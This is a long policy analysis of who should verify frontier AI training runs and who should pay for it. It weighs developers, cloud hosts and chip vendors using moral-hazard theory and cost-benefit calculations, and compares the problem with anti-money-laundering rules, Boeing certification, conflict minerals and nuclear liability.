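Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmstrom's paper, explains why a team can't fully deter shirking just by dividing its output among its members. At the best level of effort, the last dollar's worth of work adds about $1 of output. To deter a member from skipping that work, the pay rule must cut that member's pay by at least $1. But nobody knows who did less, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by that much. In a team of three, total pay would have to fall by $3 when output has fallen by only $1.

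The remedy is to stop requiring the budget to balance. In Border's example, every member gets a bonus that more than makes up for their effort if the team reaches its target, and nobody gets anything if it doesn't. For verification, the state could fine each of the three companies the full amount of the harm. Each would then save $2 million by spending $1 million, but the state would collect three times the harm, partly from companies that had done their work properly. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that this kind of remedy doesn't generally work when members dislike risk, as a small host with one large customer probably would. It also found that, among rules that do balance the budget, a "massacre" contract works in the widest range of cases. Such a contract punishes every member but one when the result is bad, so few legislators would want to defend it.

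It is better to measure each company's work separately. *Joint Production in Teams*, a later paper on Holmstrom's problem, gives a condition for when a balanced rule can produce the best effort. If each of n members makes a(i) separate choices, and outsiders can observe m separate results, such a rule almost always exists when

(sum of all a(i)) / (n − 1) < m,

and otherwise it doesn't. Three companies with one choice each give 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so outsiders need to observe at least two results. With two choices each they need at least four. A single result, such as whether a violation got through, is never enough. This is an argument against joint duties. It doesn't count against an overlapping duty in which the host answers for its own total and the developer for its own, since a regulator can inspect each one.

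### Independent layers

The main argument for overlapping checks is that any single check can fail. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification for agreements between states. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. The last column of this table is an inference about which company would have to cooperate.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Company whose help it needs |
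|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records and signs what it ran | Flaws may be impossible to fix after manufacture | Vendor |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The analysis and the devices need more research | Host |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings show how hard the chips worked, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Needs separate trusted machines | Host and developer |
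| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Mainly the developer |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully | Developer and host |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and signals | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings | None |

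A law that gives every check to a different company creates at most one layer of protection against any given violation. If the host fails to notice an undeclared run, even a careful data check by the developer won't find it. For redundancy, the law has to give at least two companies access to evidence about the same possible violation.

Security flaws in chips are one reason redundancy may be worth paying for. The chip layer offers the clearest view of what a chip did, but Baker and colleagues describe its security record as poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. If an AI chip had a flaw that couldn't be repaired, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors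 would be much easier to replace because they are separate from the chips.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and most of their value depends on this independence. Suppose each of the six catches half of all violations. If their failures are unrelated, all six miss (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Suppose instead that 5% of violations defeat every layer at once, perhaps because a government protects the cheat and silences the staff. The six then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/2)⁶, or about 6.5%, which is about four times as many. A seventh layer of the same kind would hardly help, because it would miss the same 5%.

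Checks by two companies can fail together if they rely on the same evidence. A host that classifies workloads using readings from NVIDIA's chips would rely on much the same evidence as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, so one fault in the chips' firmware could mislead both. The host's power meter would be a better second source because it doesn't depend on the chip's own reports. One company could also supply two fairly independent checks if it used different instruments and staff for each, although it might have a reason to suppress both results.

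The technical layers are also far from ready. Baker and colleagues outline plausible answers to every problem they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or seriously tested. Of the layers, whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least new technology, but they are also where a host or vendor can help least, because the people who know most about a run usually work for the developer.

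### What is a second checker worth?

The worked example for the cost comparison used L = $20 million. In it, the developer's check cost $2 million and missed 40% of violations, the host's cost $3 million and missed 20%, and the vendor's cost $6 million and missed 50%. The same formula works for combinations of companies if each company reports what it finds and a violation escapes only when all of them miss it.

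| Who checks | Cost | Share missed | Loss from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | $3m | 20% | $4m | $7m |
| Developer and host, independent misses | $5m | 8% | $1.6m | $6.6m |
| Developer and host, if the developer misses everything the host misses | $5m | 20% | $4m | $9m |
| Host and vendor, independent misses | $9m | 10% | $2m | $11m |
| All three, independent misses | $11m | 4% | $0.8m | $11.8m |

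If the developer and the host miss things independently, having both check lowers the total cost by $0.4 million compared with the host alone, so the least-cost principle justifies sharing without any appeal to fairness. But if the developer overlooks everything that the host overlooks, the developer's check wastes $2 million.

What matters is how often the developer catches a violation that the host has missed. If q is the share of those violations that the developer also misses, the pair's total is

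5 + 0.2 × q × 20 = 5 + 4q,

which is below $7 million when q is below 50%. Independence means q = 40%, so the margin is narrow.

Whether sharing the duty is worthwhile also depends on how many violations are deliberate. In the same example, the developer misses 10% of accidental violations and 70% of deliberate ones, while the host misses 20% of each. Using both gives the lowest total when about 15% to 67% of violations are deliberate. The developer alone is better below that range, and the host alone is better above it because the developer would catch too few additional violations to justify a second check. Adding the developer's check to the host's is therefore most useful when accidental and deliberate violations are both fairly common.

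A regulator could try to measure q by planting violations, but it would need many. If it planted 100, the host would miss about 20. If the developer also missed eight of those 20, the estimate of q would be 40%. With so few cases, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so the test wouldn't show whether q is above or below 50%.

Higher stakes make a second checker more attractive. With independent misses, the pair beats the host when

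5 + 0.08L < 3 + 0.2L,

or when L exceeds about $17 million. Adding the vendor to the pair is worthwhile only when

11 + 0.04L < 5 + 0.08L,

which requires L to exceed $150 million. If a violation would do $2 billion of harm, as in the worked example, the chance of one would have to rise from 1% to 7.5% before the vendor's check paid for itself.

These thresholds assume that each company uses evidence it already has. Moving evidence between companies means paying for secure machines, legal agreements and staff. If this cost $3 million, the pair's total at L = $20 million would be $9.6 million, and would be lower than the host's only when L exceeded about $42 million. Distance can also make the check worse. If the developer's share of misses rose from 40% to 60% because it had to work from someone else's records, the threshold would rise further, to $62.5 million.

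Many overlapping checks can avoid most of this cost. To check total compute, the developer and the host each report one number to the regulator, which compares them. Neither needs to see the other's files unless the numbers disagree. The cost is harder to avoid when checking the training data twice, because all the evidence starts with the developer and someone would have to move it or open it to inspection.

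### Where fairness decides

If overlap doesn't pay for itself, it needs another justification. Wanting every company to contribute is a weak one, since a company can contribute money. In the example, adding the vendor's check raises the total from $6.6 million to $11.8 million. A legislator who thinks NVIDIA should contribute more could instead charge it part of the $5 million that the other two checks cost.

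Protecting the public is a better reason for sharing the duty. The companies pay for the checks, but other people suffer most of the harm from what the checks miss. So we can ask how heavily a dollar of harm to the public must count, relative to a dollar the companies spend, for an extra check to be worthwhile.

| Change, at L = $20m | Extra cost to companies | Harm avoided | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
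| Add the developer to the host | $2m | $2.4m | 0.8 |
| The same, with $3m for moving information | $5m | $2.4m | 2.1 |
| Add the vendor to both | $6m | $0.8m | 7.5 |

A legislator who counts both equally would choose only the first. Someone who counts harm to people who never accepted the risk three times as much would also accept the second. Few people would accept the third, since spending the same $6 million on almost any other safeguard would probably protect the public better. If the developer misses everything the host misses, the extra check prevents nothing, so no weight on that harm could justify it.

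### When one company's duty changes another's effort

The calculations so far use a fixed miss rate for each company. But a developer may check a run less carefully if it knows the host will check it too.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a similar response between the maker of a general-purpose AI model and a company that adapts it for customers. The two agree how to split the revenue, then the model maker chooses a level of safety, which the second company can raise. Safety brings in revenue, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

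With the simplest numbers in the model and an equal split of revenue, the model maker raises safety to 0.25 and the second company raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator requires the second company to deliver safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the level reached without any rule, the model maker can stop investing because it knows the second company must make up the difference. Final safety falls to 0.49. The model maker's profit rises to about 0.25, while the second company's falls to almost nothing.

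Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind lowers safety in every version of their basic model in which both companies share the revenue. Well-chosen rules that bind both companies raise it. If the model maker must reach 0.5 and the second company must reach 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company earns 0.25. The companies could not have reached this result by a simple promise, because the second company would have gained by doing less once the model maker had invested.

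In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who may then relax their own controls. He argues that asking which single company is best placed to prevent harm misses the point, because a rule for one company changes what the others do. This is a serious objection to the least-cost principle as people usually apply it, but legislators can still look for the lowest total cost once they account for how companies will react.

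The worked example can show a similar effect in verification. Suppose the developer voluntarily does its $2 million check, which leaves $8 million of expected harm, for a total of $10 million. A new law then requires the host to do a token check that costs $0.5 million and misses half of all violations. If the developer carries on as before, the total falls to $6.5 million. If the developer stops because the host now has the duty, expected harm rises to $10 million and the total to $10.5 million. A law that adds a duty for the host should therefore also set a minimum duty for the developer.

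Weak rules may not backfire in real markets. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI model provider bargains over its fees with several competing customers. In this model, customers spend less on safety when the provider spends more, but total safety doesn't fall. A minimum standard for either side leaves total safety the same or raises it, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

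Minimum duties on both companies do well in both models, as long as the standards aren't too strict, but neither result is a reliable forecast for training runs. Neither model includes cloud hosts or chip vendors, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. In both models, companies also gain something from safety, through higher revenue or fewer costly accidents, whereas a host may gain nothing from discovering that its largest customer has broken a rule.

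### Who pays once prices adjust?

A company that performs a check can try to recover the cost from its customers. The host's $3 million check comes to about 11 cents for each of the 26.5 million chip-hours in the example run. If the host charged $3 per chip-hour, or about $80 million in total, recovering the full cost would add a little under 4% to the customer's bill.

How much of the increase sticks depends on the market. Economists measure this with elasticities, which state how strongly buyers and sellers respond to a change in price. In a competitive market where every seller faces the same extra cost per hour, the share that buyers bear is

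supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

If a 1% rise in rent leads hosts to offer 2% more chip-hours and developers to want 1% fewer, developers bear 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds, of the cost. That is $2 million of the $3 million.

Hosts can't always pass the cost on to developers, even when chips are scarce. If hosts can't add any capacity this year (a supply elasticity of zero) and already charge as much as developers will pay, they bear the whole cost. If they have been charging less than that and keeping a waiting list, they can raise the rent. As companies build new data centres, developers will tend to bear more of the cost. The cost is also harder to pass on if the duty covers only some hosts, because customers can move to the others.

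The form of the charge matters too. Tsoy compares charging customers per token with charging them a subscription. Subscriptions don't discourage use as per-token fees do, and in his model they also lead the provider to invest more in safety. The nearest equivalents for a host are a surcharge per chip-hour and a fixed fee for each large run. A surcharge on all customers would make people who never train large models pay for checks on those who do. A fixed fee avoids this, but a $3 million fee would add less than 4% to an $80 million rental and 38% to an $8 million one. Charging by the hour, but only above the legal threshold for large runs, would be a reasonable compromise.

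Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Its customers would be willing to pay more as a group, but they bargain separately, so they don't. He suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. A host faces a similar problem with metering. A good system would help every developer prove its honesty, but no single developer has much reason to pay for it.

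### One company checks, the others help to pay

These points suggest a compromise: the best-placed company does the check, all three companies share the bill, and an independent party vouches for the result. For total compute, the host would do the check. Suppose this costs $3 million and an outside auditor costs another $0.5 million. If the companies split the $3.5 million in proportion to their layered Shapley shares, the developer would pay $2.53 million, the host $0.78 million and the vendor $0.19 million.

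At L = $20 million, an auditor that adds $0.5 million to the cost is worthwhile only if it reduces the host's misses from 20% to below 17.5%. Reading the host's report and signing it would probably not achieve this. The auditor might instead compare the chip-hours with readings from a separate power meter, or visit the site to look for machines missing from the accounts. The regulator should choose the auditor and pay it from the shared fund, so that the host can't replace an auditor for finding too many problems.

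If the fund repaid a fixed share of the host's spending, the host would bear only 22 cents of each extra dollar and might buy equipment it wanted for other reasons. A fixed fee would avoid this, but the host could then increase its profit by checking less. The auditor could discourage that by planting violations and penalizing the host for each one it missed. Suppose checking less would save the host $1 million a year and raise its miss rate from 20% to 40%. With ten planted violations a year, the host would expect to miss two more, so a penalty of more than $0.5 million per miss would outweigh the savings.

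This arrangement settles several of the disputes about sharing. The check stays close to the evidence, and the companies pay for it only once. The host is responsible for doing the check properly, and the developer for the accuracy of what it declares. The companies' contributions don't depend on the result, so Holmstrom's problem doesn't arise in the way it would with a shared fine. But a company that only contributes money has no reason to help with the work, so if the host needs technical information about the chips, the law should separately require the vendor to supply it.

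Some unfairness remains. The host risks penalties and lawsuits over a danger the developer created, and the fee may not cover that risk. Honest developers pay for checks that exist partly because others might cheat. Fines on cheaters could refund some of this money, but only if the checks catch them. The vendor may also raise its prices to pass its $0.19 million on to the host, and the host may pass its share on to the developer, whatever the legislator intended.

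Even if the auditor cut the misses to 15%, the people exposed to the model would still face $3 million of expected harm, more than any of the three companies pays towards the check. Dividing the bill differently among the companies wouldn't change that. Better checks would reduce the harm, and insurance or a compensation fund could cover some of the rest, though money is a poor remedy for the worst harms.

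## What happened when other industries shared or concentrated checking duties?

Nobody has yet tried to share the cost of checking training runs, or to pay auditors from a common fund. But governments have long made private companies do checks for them. Banks look for money from crime, aircraft makers certify parts of their own designs, and manufacturers trace the metals in their products. Nuclear law instead makes one company liable for accidents that another may have caused.

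### Banks and their customers

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to verify their customers' identities and to report cash deposits above $10,000 and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Banks are an obvious choice for this job because they see payments that the police can't. In 2018 they filed over 975,000 reports of suspicious activity and nearly 14 million reports of cash transactions, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act* by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

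GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on anti-money-laundering duties in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses for the three smallest banks and 0.6% for the three largest. The banks spent an average of $15 on checks for each new account, and one very large bank spent $44. Staff needed about half an hour to check a personal account and more than an hour for a business account, where they often had to find out who owned the company. The 11 banks aren't a representative sample, and the estimates leave out indirect costs and fines.

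Worldwide figures are much rougher. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, gives an estimate of over $200 billion for 2023 spending on financial-crime compliance. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the cost above $300 billion a year. Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. On Pol's figures, businesses spend about $100 for every dollar the authorities intercept.

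Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings can't be definitive. In an interview for ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations*, he gave a range of interception rates from 0.1% to 3.3%. If the whole world achieved the highest rate, authorities would intercept $99 billion a year, and businesses would spend about $2 for each dollar recovered, using the lower estimate of compliance costs. Money recovered is also a poor measure of how much crime the rules deter. Ferwerda (2018) found that officials across the European Union disagreed about the policy's purpose. Some wanted to reduce money laundering, while others wanted to confiscate assets, fight tax evasion or simply comply with international standards.

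The reports help investigators. GAO's survey of six federal agencies found that more than 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used them between 2015 and 2018. But fewer than 1% of local law enforcement agencies could search the database directly, and only 4 to 8% of state and local police departments asked anyone else to search it in 2018. A regulator that required cloud hosts to file reports would similarly need enough people with access to those reports and the skill to use them.

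Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no sign that money laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They partly blame the banks, which can earn a good deal from launderers. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarizes their study, reports that virtually every large American and Western European bank has paid fines for violations, in many cases with the board of directors involved. Large fines seem to have had little effect on the banks' share prices, and may even have raised them.

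Banks have also dropped customers who are expensive or risky to check, a practice known as de-risking. In a GAO survey, an estimated 80% (plus or minus 11 percentage points) of banks near the south-western US border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some banks have cut ties with whole countries. Presumably many of the people who lost services were honest, and a bank that closes a suspicious account can no longer watch it.

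A cloud host has much the same conflict of interest as a bank. It might drop a small foreign developer whose ownership is hard to establish, but fail to report misconduct by a large one that rents most of the host's chips. For the developers that matter most, the host would then not meet Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must reliably stop misconduct.

Cloud hosts, however, have far fewer large customers to check than banks have accounts. The bank that spent $44 per account opened more than 100,000 accounts in the year. A host could spend a thousand times as much, or $44,000, on checking the developer in the example run and add less than 0.1% to the developer's $80 million bill. It could afford to have people investigate each large customer instead of relying on automatic alerts.

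### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it in the United States. Under a programme that Congress mandated, the agency lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this work on its behalf. These employees know the design well, and the arrangement saves public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work inside the agency would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

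The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. They found that Boeing had withheld test data about its MCAS software. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, while federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond within four. The staff also described several occasions when Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA sometimes overruled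 its own technical experts.

The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that the aircraft had been "compliant and not safe". A training run could also comply with a law that required the wrong tests and still produce a dangerous model.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at the largest manufacturers. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can be fined, and manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS. An expert panel reported in 2024 that changes at Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that retaliation was still possible, for instance through decisions about their pay.

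The FAA had also stopped Boeing from certifying individual finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. It partly restored that power in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement could help measure what a self-checker misses. If FAA inspectors regularly found more defects in their weeks than Boeing found in its own, the difference would be a rough estimate of how many more defects Boeing misses than the FAA does.

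OpenAI's proposed safety cases have a similar weakness. The leaders who could veto a run and the colleague who writes the dissenting report would all depend on the developer for pay and promotion. Legal protection would help them, but Boeing's experience suggests it wouldn't remove the pressure.

The cost argument for delegation is weaker for training runs, since an agency would oversee a handful of frontier developers rather than every part of every aircraft. A developer that hides a bad test result may also go undetected for years, whereas a crash is public and investigators can usually recover flight data from the wreckage. Still, manufacturers' employees had certified parts of many other aircraft that flew safely, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegation always fails.

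### Manufacturers and conflict minerals

In eastern Congo, armed groups have financed themselves by taxing or controlling mines that produce tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. The US Congress tried to reduce this income through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Since 2014, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, has required manufacturers to report what they can find out about where these metals in their products came from.

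Most of these manufacturers are several steps removed from any mine, because the metals pass through traders, smelters and component makers. A company may have around 1,000 suppliers. Congress seems to have chosen the manufacturers because the SEC already had authority over them. Export law gave cloud hosts and chip vendors their duties for a similar reason.

The SEC predicted in 2012 that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion to start complying, and then $207 million to $609 million a year. The best-known estimate of what they actually spent, $709 million and six million staff hours, comes from a 2015 newspaper report. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited it in a letter asking President Trump to end or relax the rule. It works out to about $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed reports in 2014. The $709 million is well below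 the SEC's prediction for the first phase, but the two figures may not cover the same costs, since suppliers who file nothing also have to answer questions.

Many companies still couldn't trace their minerals. In GAO's samples, the share of investigating companies that failed to establish the origin was 67% for 2015 and 44% for 2020. It was 53% for 2022 filings, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023), and 62% for 2023 filings, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The last figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. If the earlier ones are about as uncertain, the fall between 2015 and 2020 is probably real, but the rise from 53% to 62% could be chance. The share that could determine whether their minerals had financed armed groups rose from about 3% in 2015 to 15% in 2023.

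Enquiries go wrong on the way down the chain. Among companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 42% didn't get a reply from all of them, and 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Suppose each company in a chain passes on correct information nine times in ten. After two companies the answer is right 81% of the time, and after five it is right only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. Companies that copy one another's mistakes would change the exact number, but a longer chain gives more chances for an error.

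GAO calls smelters and refiners a "choke point" because only a limited number of them process these metals. Auditing them takes far fewer enquiries than asking every supplier, and 79% of the companies used data from such audits in 2023. But some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that the rule doesn't apply to many of their direct customers. Some programmes also don't disclose which countries each smelter buys from, for commercial reasons. The tags meant to trace minerals from the mine can be unreliable too. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tracing scheme had tagged minerals from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, as if they came from approved ones.

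The rule raised awareness of the problem and encouraged companies to trace their supplies, but GAO found no evidence that it had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Violence had spread around small gold mines, perhaps partly because gold is easier to smuggle than the other metals. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that didn't materially change its results.

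In their letter, the House committee's leaders quote a Rwandan official who told Congress in 2015 that the market had become "Africa-free" instead of conflict-free. They blame the rule for driving American companies out of the region, much as banks have left risky countries. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill to repeal the rule, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 7085* (2026). The rule still applied to reports due that June, though the law firm Skadden notes that the SEC had relaxed enforcement of some provisions.

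The chain behind a training run is shorter, but NVIDIA has the same kind of difficulty with its customers' customers' customers. The American remote-access rule also relies on the seller to make enquiries. Large cloud hosts are a little like smelters, because there are few of them and nearly every large run on rented chips must use one. A regulator would therefore learn more by dealing directly with the hosts than by asking vendors to question them.

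Metal from different mines can't be traced to its source after a smelter mixes it, but a vendor can identify an AI chip without relying on intermediaries. Finished weights are more like gold because they are valuable, easy to move and hard to trace once they leave the data centre.

### Nuclear operators and their suppliers

Most countries' nuclear laws let accident victims claim compensation only from the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator is normally liable without proof of fault, usually up to a limit, and must carry insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has much the same effect in the United States, because the operator's insurance also covers anyone else who is liable.

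The main reason is that insurers limit how much they will risk on one accident. Suppose they are willing to lose $1 billion. If the operator and nine suppliers all had to buy separate cover, an accident might trigger all ten policies, so insurers could offer each company only $100 million. Victims might then have to win ten lawsuits to collect what one policy could have paid. Trout explains that making one company liable reduces litigation and keeps premiums down, and that a limit on its liability keeps premiums affordable when nobody knows how bad an accident could be.

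American nuclear operators also share the cost of a severe accident. Each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. One operator's carelessness can therefore cost all the others money.

This gives operators and insurers a reason to inspect plants. According to Trout, the insurance pool sends its own engineers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects plants separately. A mutual insurer that many plants use requires them to join the institute. When one utility ignored the institute, it took its warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result.

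Trout considers the nuclear system a success, but it is hard to know how much safety the insurance added, because serious accidents are too rare for good statistics and federal inspectors were also at work. The system's largest American test so far, Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, far less than today's limit.

The chief objection to making the operator solely liable is that a supplier at fault can escape liability. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, several thousand people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court rejected the claim in 2016 because the law made the plant's operator solely liable, so the court didn't need to decide whether the designs were at fault.

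India tried a compromise in its 2010 liability law, which legislators wrote with the Bhopal chemical disaster in mind. The law let a nuclear operator recover its costs from a supplier of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and in December 2025 the Indian parliament removed that right except where a contract provides for it or someone caused the damage deliberately. Supporters of channelling all liability to the operator can fairly cite this as evidence that suppliers' liability is expensive. But a supplier that refuses to do business without protection may also know that its risks are large.

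Channelling all liability to the developer suits some risks from training runs, because few companies could cause a catastrophe and victims would need a company they can identify and sue. It suits faulty chips less well, because NVIDIA would have less reason to repair its attestation. The law could make the developer pay the victims first and then let it recover money from a vendor or host that had knowingly made a false statement. That right would need limits, or the insurance problem would return.

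The operator, the regulator, the insurers and the industry body all examine a nuclear plant before any accident. Channelling determines only who pays afterwards, so nuclear law isn't a precedent for relying on one company's evidence. Developers may be less willing than utilities to let their peers inspect them, because frontier developers compete directly, unlike most nuclear utilities.

### Cost, independence and distance from the evidence

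Comparisons between these industries can only be suggestive, since researchers studied the cases partly because something went wrong, and the industries differ from training runs in several ways.

| Industry | Number of checkers | Violations or accidents | Checker's financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Thousands of banks | Common | Earns money from the customer |
| Aircraft certification | A few large manufacturers | Disasters are rare | Is checking its own product |
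| Conflict minerals | About 1,000 filing companies | Common near some mines | Buys from the suppliers it questions |
| Nuclear power | Insurers, operators and an industry body | Serious accidents are rare | Insurers and other operators pay after a severe accident |
| Training runs | A few developers, hosts and vendors | Frequency unknown | Host earns money from the developer |

Checking is expensive in banking mainly because banks have so many customers and transactions. If the world had 50 regulated training runs a year and each cost $3.5 million to check, the total would be $175 million, less than a thousandth of RUSI's figure for financial crime. A regulator could afford to examine each run closely. Small hosts might still need help from the shared fund, as the figures for small banks suggest.

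Companies that have evidence of a problem may still have commercial reasons not to report it, as the banks did with suspicious payments and Boeing did with the simulator result. The nuclear insurers had the opposite incentive because an accident would cost them money. These cases support making an auditor of training runs pay for the violations it misses. The penalty would have to exceed what the auditor could gain by pleasing the developer, and the banks' fines suggest that even billions of dollars may not be enough when the business is very profitable.

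Even a company that asks sincerely may get a useless answer if it is at the far end of a long supply chain. For training data, an independent inspector with access to the developer's files would avoid this problem.

Banks and manufacturers found they could avoid some checks by not dealing with risky customers or regions. Cloud hosts could do the same. A law could discourage this by paying for difficult checks from the shared fund and requiring hosts to tell the regulator whenever they refuse a large customer on safety grounds.

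Lawmakers should also decide in advance how they will measure success. Congress ordered GAO to assess the conflict-minerals rule regularly, and GAO published 17 related reports before its last one in 2024, so Congress has good evidence that the rule didn't reduce the violence. Banks have filed money-laundering reports for half a century, but nobody can say with much confidence how much laundering those reports prevent.

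## Who verifies when one company fills every role, or a run crosses borders?

A cloud host's bill is good evidence of a run's size because the customer can hardly alter it. Google doesn't need to send a bill when it trains a Gemini model, because it designs its own AI chips (TPUs), runs the data centres and trains the model itself. A regulator who asked the chip vendor, the host and the developer for separate records would receive all three from Google.

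### How far have the roles merged?

Many other companies combine two of the roles. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which runs Colossus 2, so the developer is also the host. According to iG's *Qual o risco do investimento 'circular' entre empresas de IA* (2026), Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's clouds and also buys their chips, so in each case the host is also the vendor. The last column of this table is an inference about what evidence remains.

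| Developer | Chip vendor | Cloud host | Best record from outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on its own chips | Google | Google | The electricity supplier's meter |
| xAI, at Colossus 2 | NVIDIA | SpaceX, its parent | NVIDIA's list of the chips it sold |
| Anthropic, on Amazon's chips | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's bill |
| The developer in the example run | A separate company | A separate company | The host's bill |

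Even Amazon's bill is less independent than it looks, because Amazon owns part of Anthropic. According to the economist Dean Baker's *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, and Google's parent Alphabet invested $10 billion in 2026. Lider's *Kružne milijarde* reports that AMD, a rival of NVIDIA, invested $5 billion in Anthropic in a deal tied to two gigawatts of AMD's chips.

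NVIDIA has shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and in the hosts CoreWeave and Nebius. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s web of AI bets* adds that NVIDIA has promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unused capacity and has reportedly guaranteed up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre. If a safety problem shut down that data centre's main customer, NVIDIA might have to pay.

*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) points out that these stakes don't give the investors control. But they can easily outweigh a host's other reasons to be honest. Suppose a host owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and reporting a violation would reduce the developer's value by 10%. The host would lose $5 billion, more than sixty times the $80 million rent for the example run.

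Some hosts also have a reason to be too harsh. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ixbt.com, describes this conflict using Anthropic's share prospectus. Before relying on such a host's report, a regulator would have to consider whether it could be too harsh or too lenient.

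### What happens to lowest cost and fairness?

Checking is easier inside one company because nobody has to negotiate access or hide secrets from a supplier, but it may also catch far fewer violations. In the worked example, the developer missed 10% of accidental violations and 70% of deliberate ones, and the host missed 20% of each. When the two were separate companies and their misses were independent, together they missed 8% of all violations.

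Suppose the developer and host merge, and managers who hide a violation can silence both teams. The teams still miss only 2% of accidents, but they now miss 70% of deliberate violations. If accidents and deliberate violations are equally common, the teams miss 36% overall, and the expected loss rises from $1.6 million to $7.2 million. With only the developer's team checking, the expected loss would be $8 million, so the host team's $3 million check prevents only $0.8 million of harm. Applying the least-cost principle would mean dropping that check and leaving the company to verify itself.

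Dividing the bill by role would also be pointless, because the same company would pay all three Shapley shares and could record them under any department it liked.

Fairness between companies still matters, because some charges would favour a company that fills every role over its rivals. A levy on chip sales would raise nothing from chips that Google makes and keeps, while a developer renting NVIDIA's chips would probably pay the levy through higher rent. A charge per chip-hour above the legal threshold would treat both companies alike.

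### Internal units, auditors or inspectors?

The cheapest remedy is a separate internal unit. Google's data-centre staff, for example, could report a run's chip-hours to a board committee without going through the people who train Gemini. They know the systems, and no secrets would leave the company. This should work reasonably well for unintentional errors, but the staff would still depend on the same chief executive for pay and promotion. Legal protection did not fully solve that problem at Boeing.

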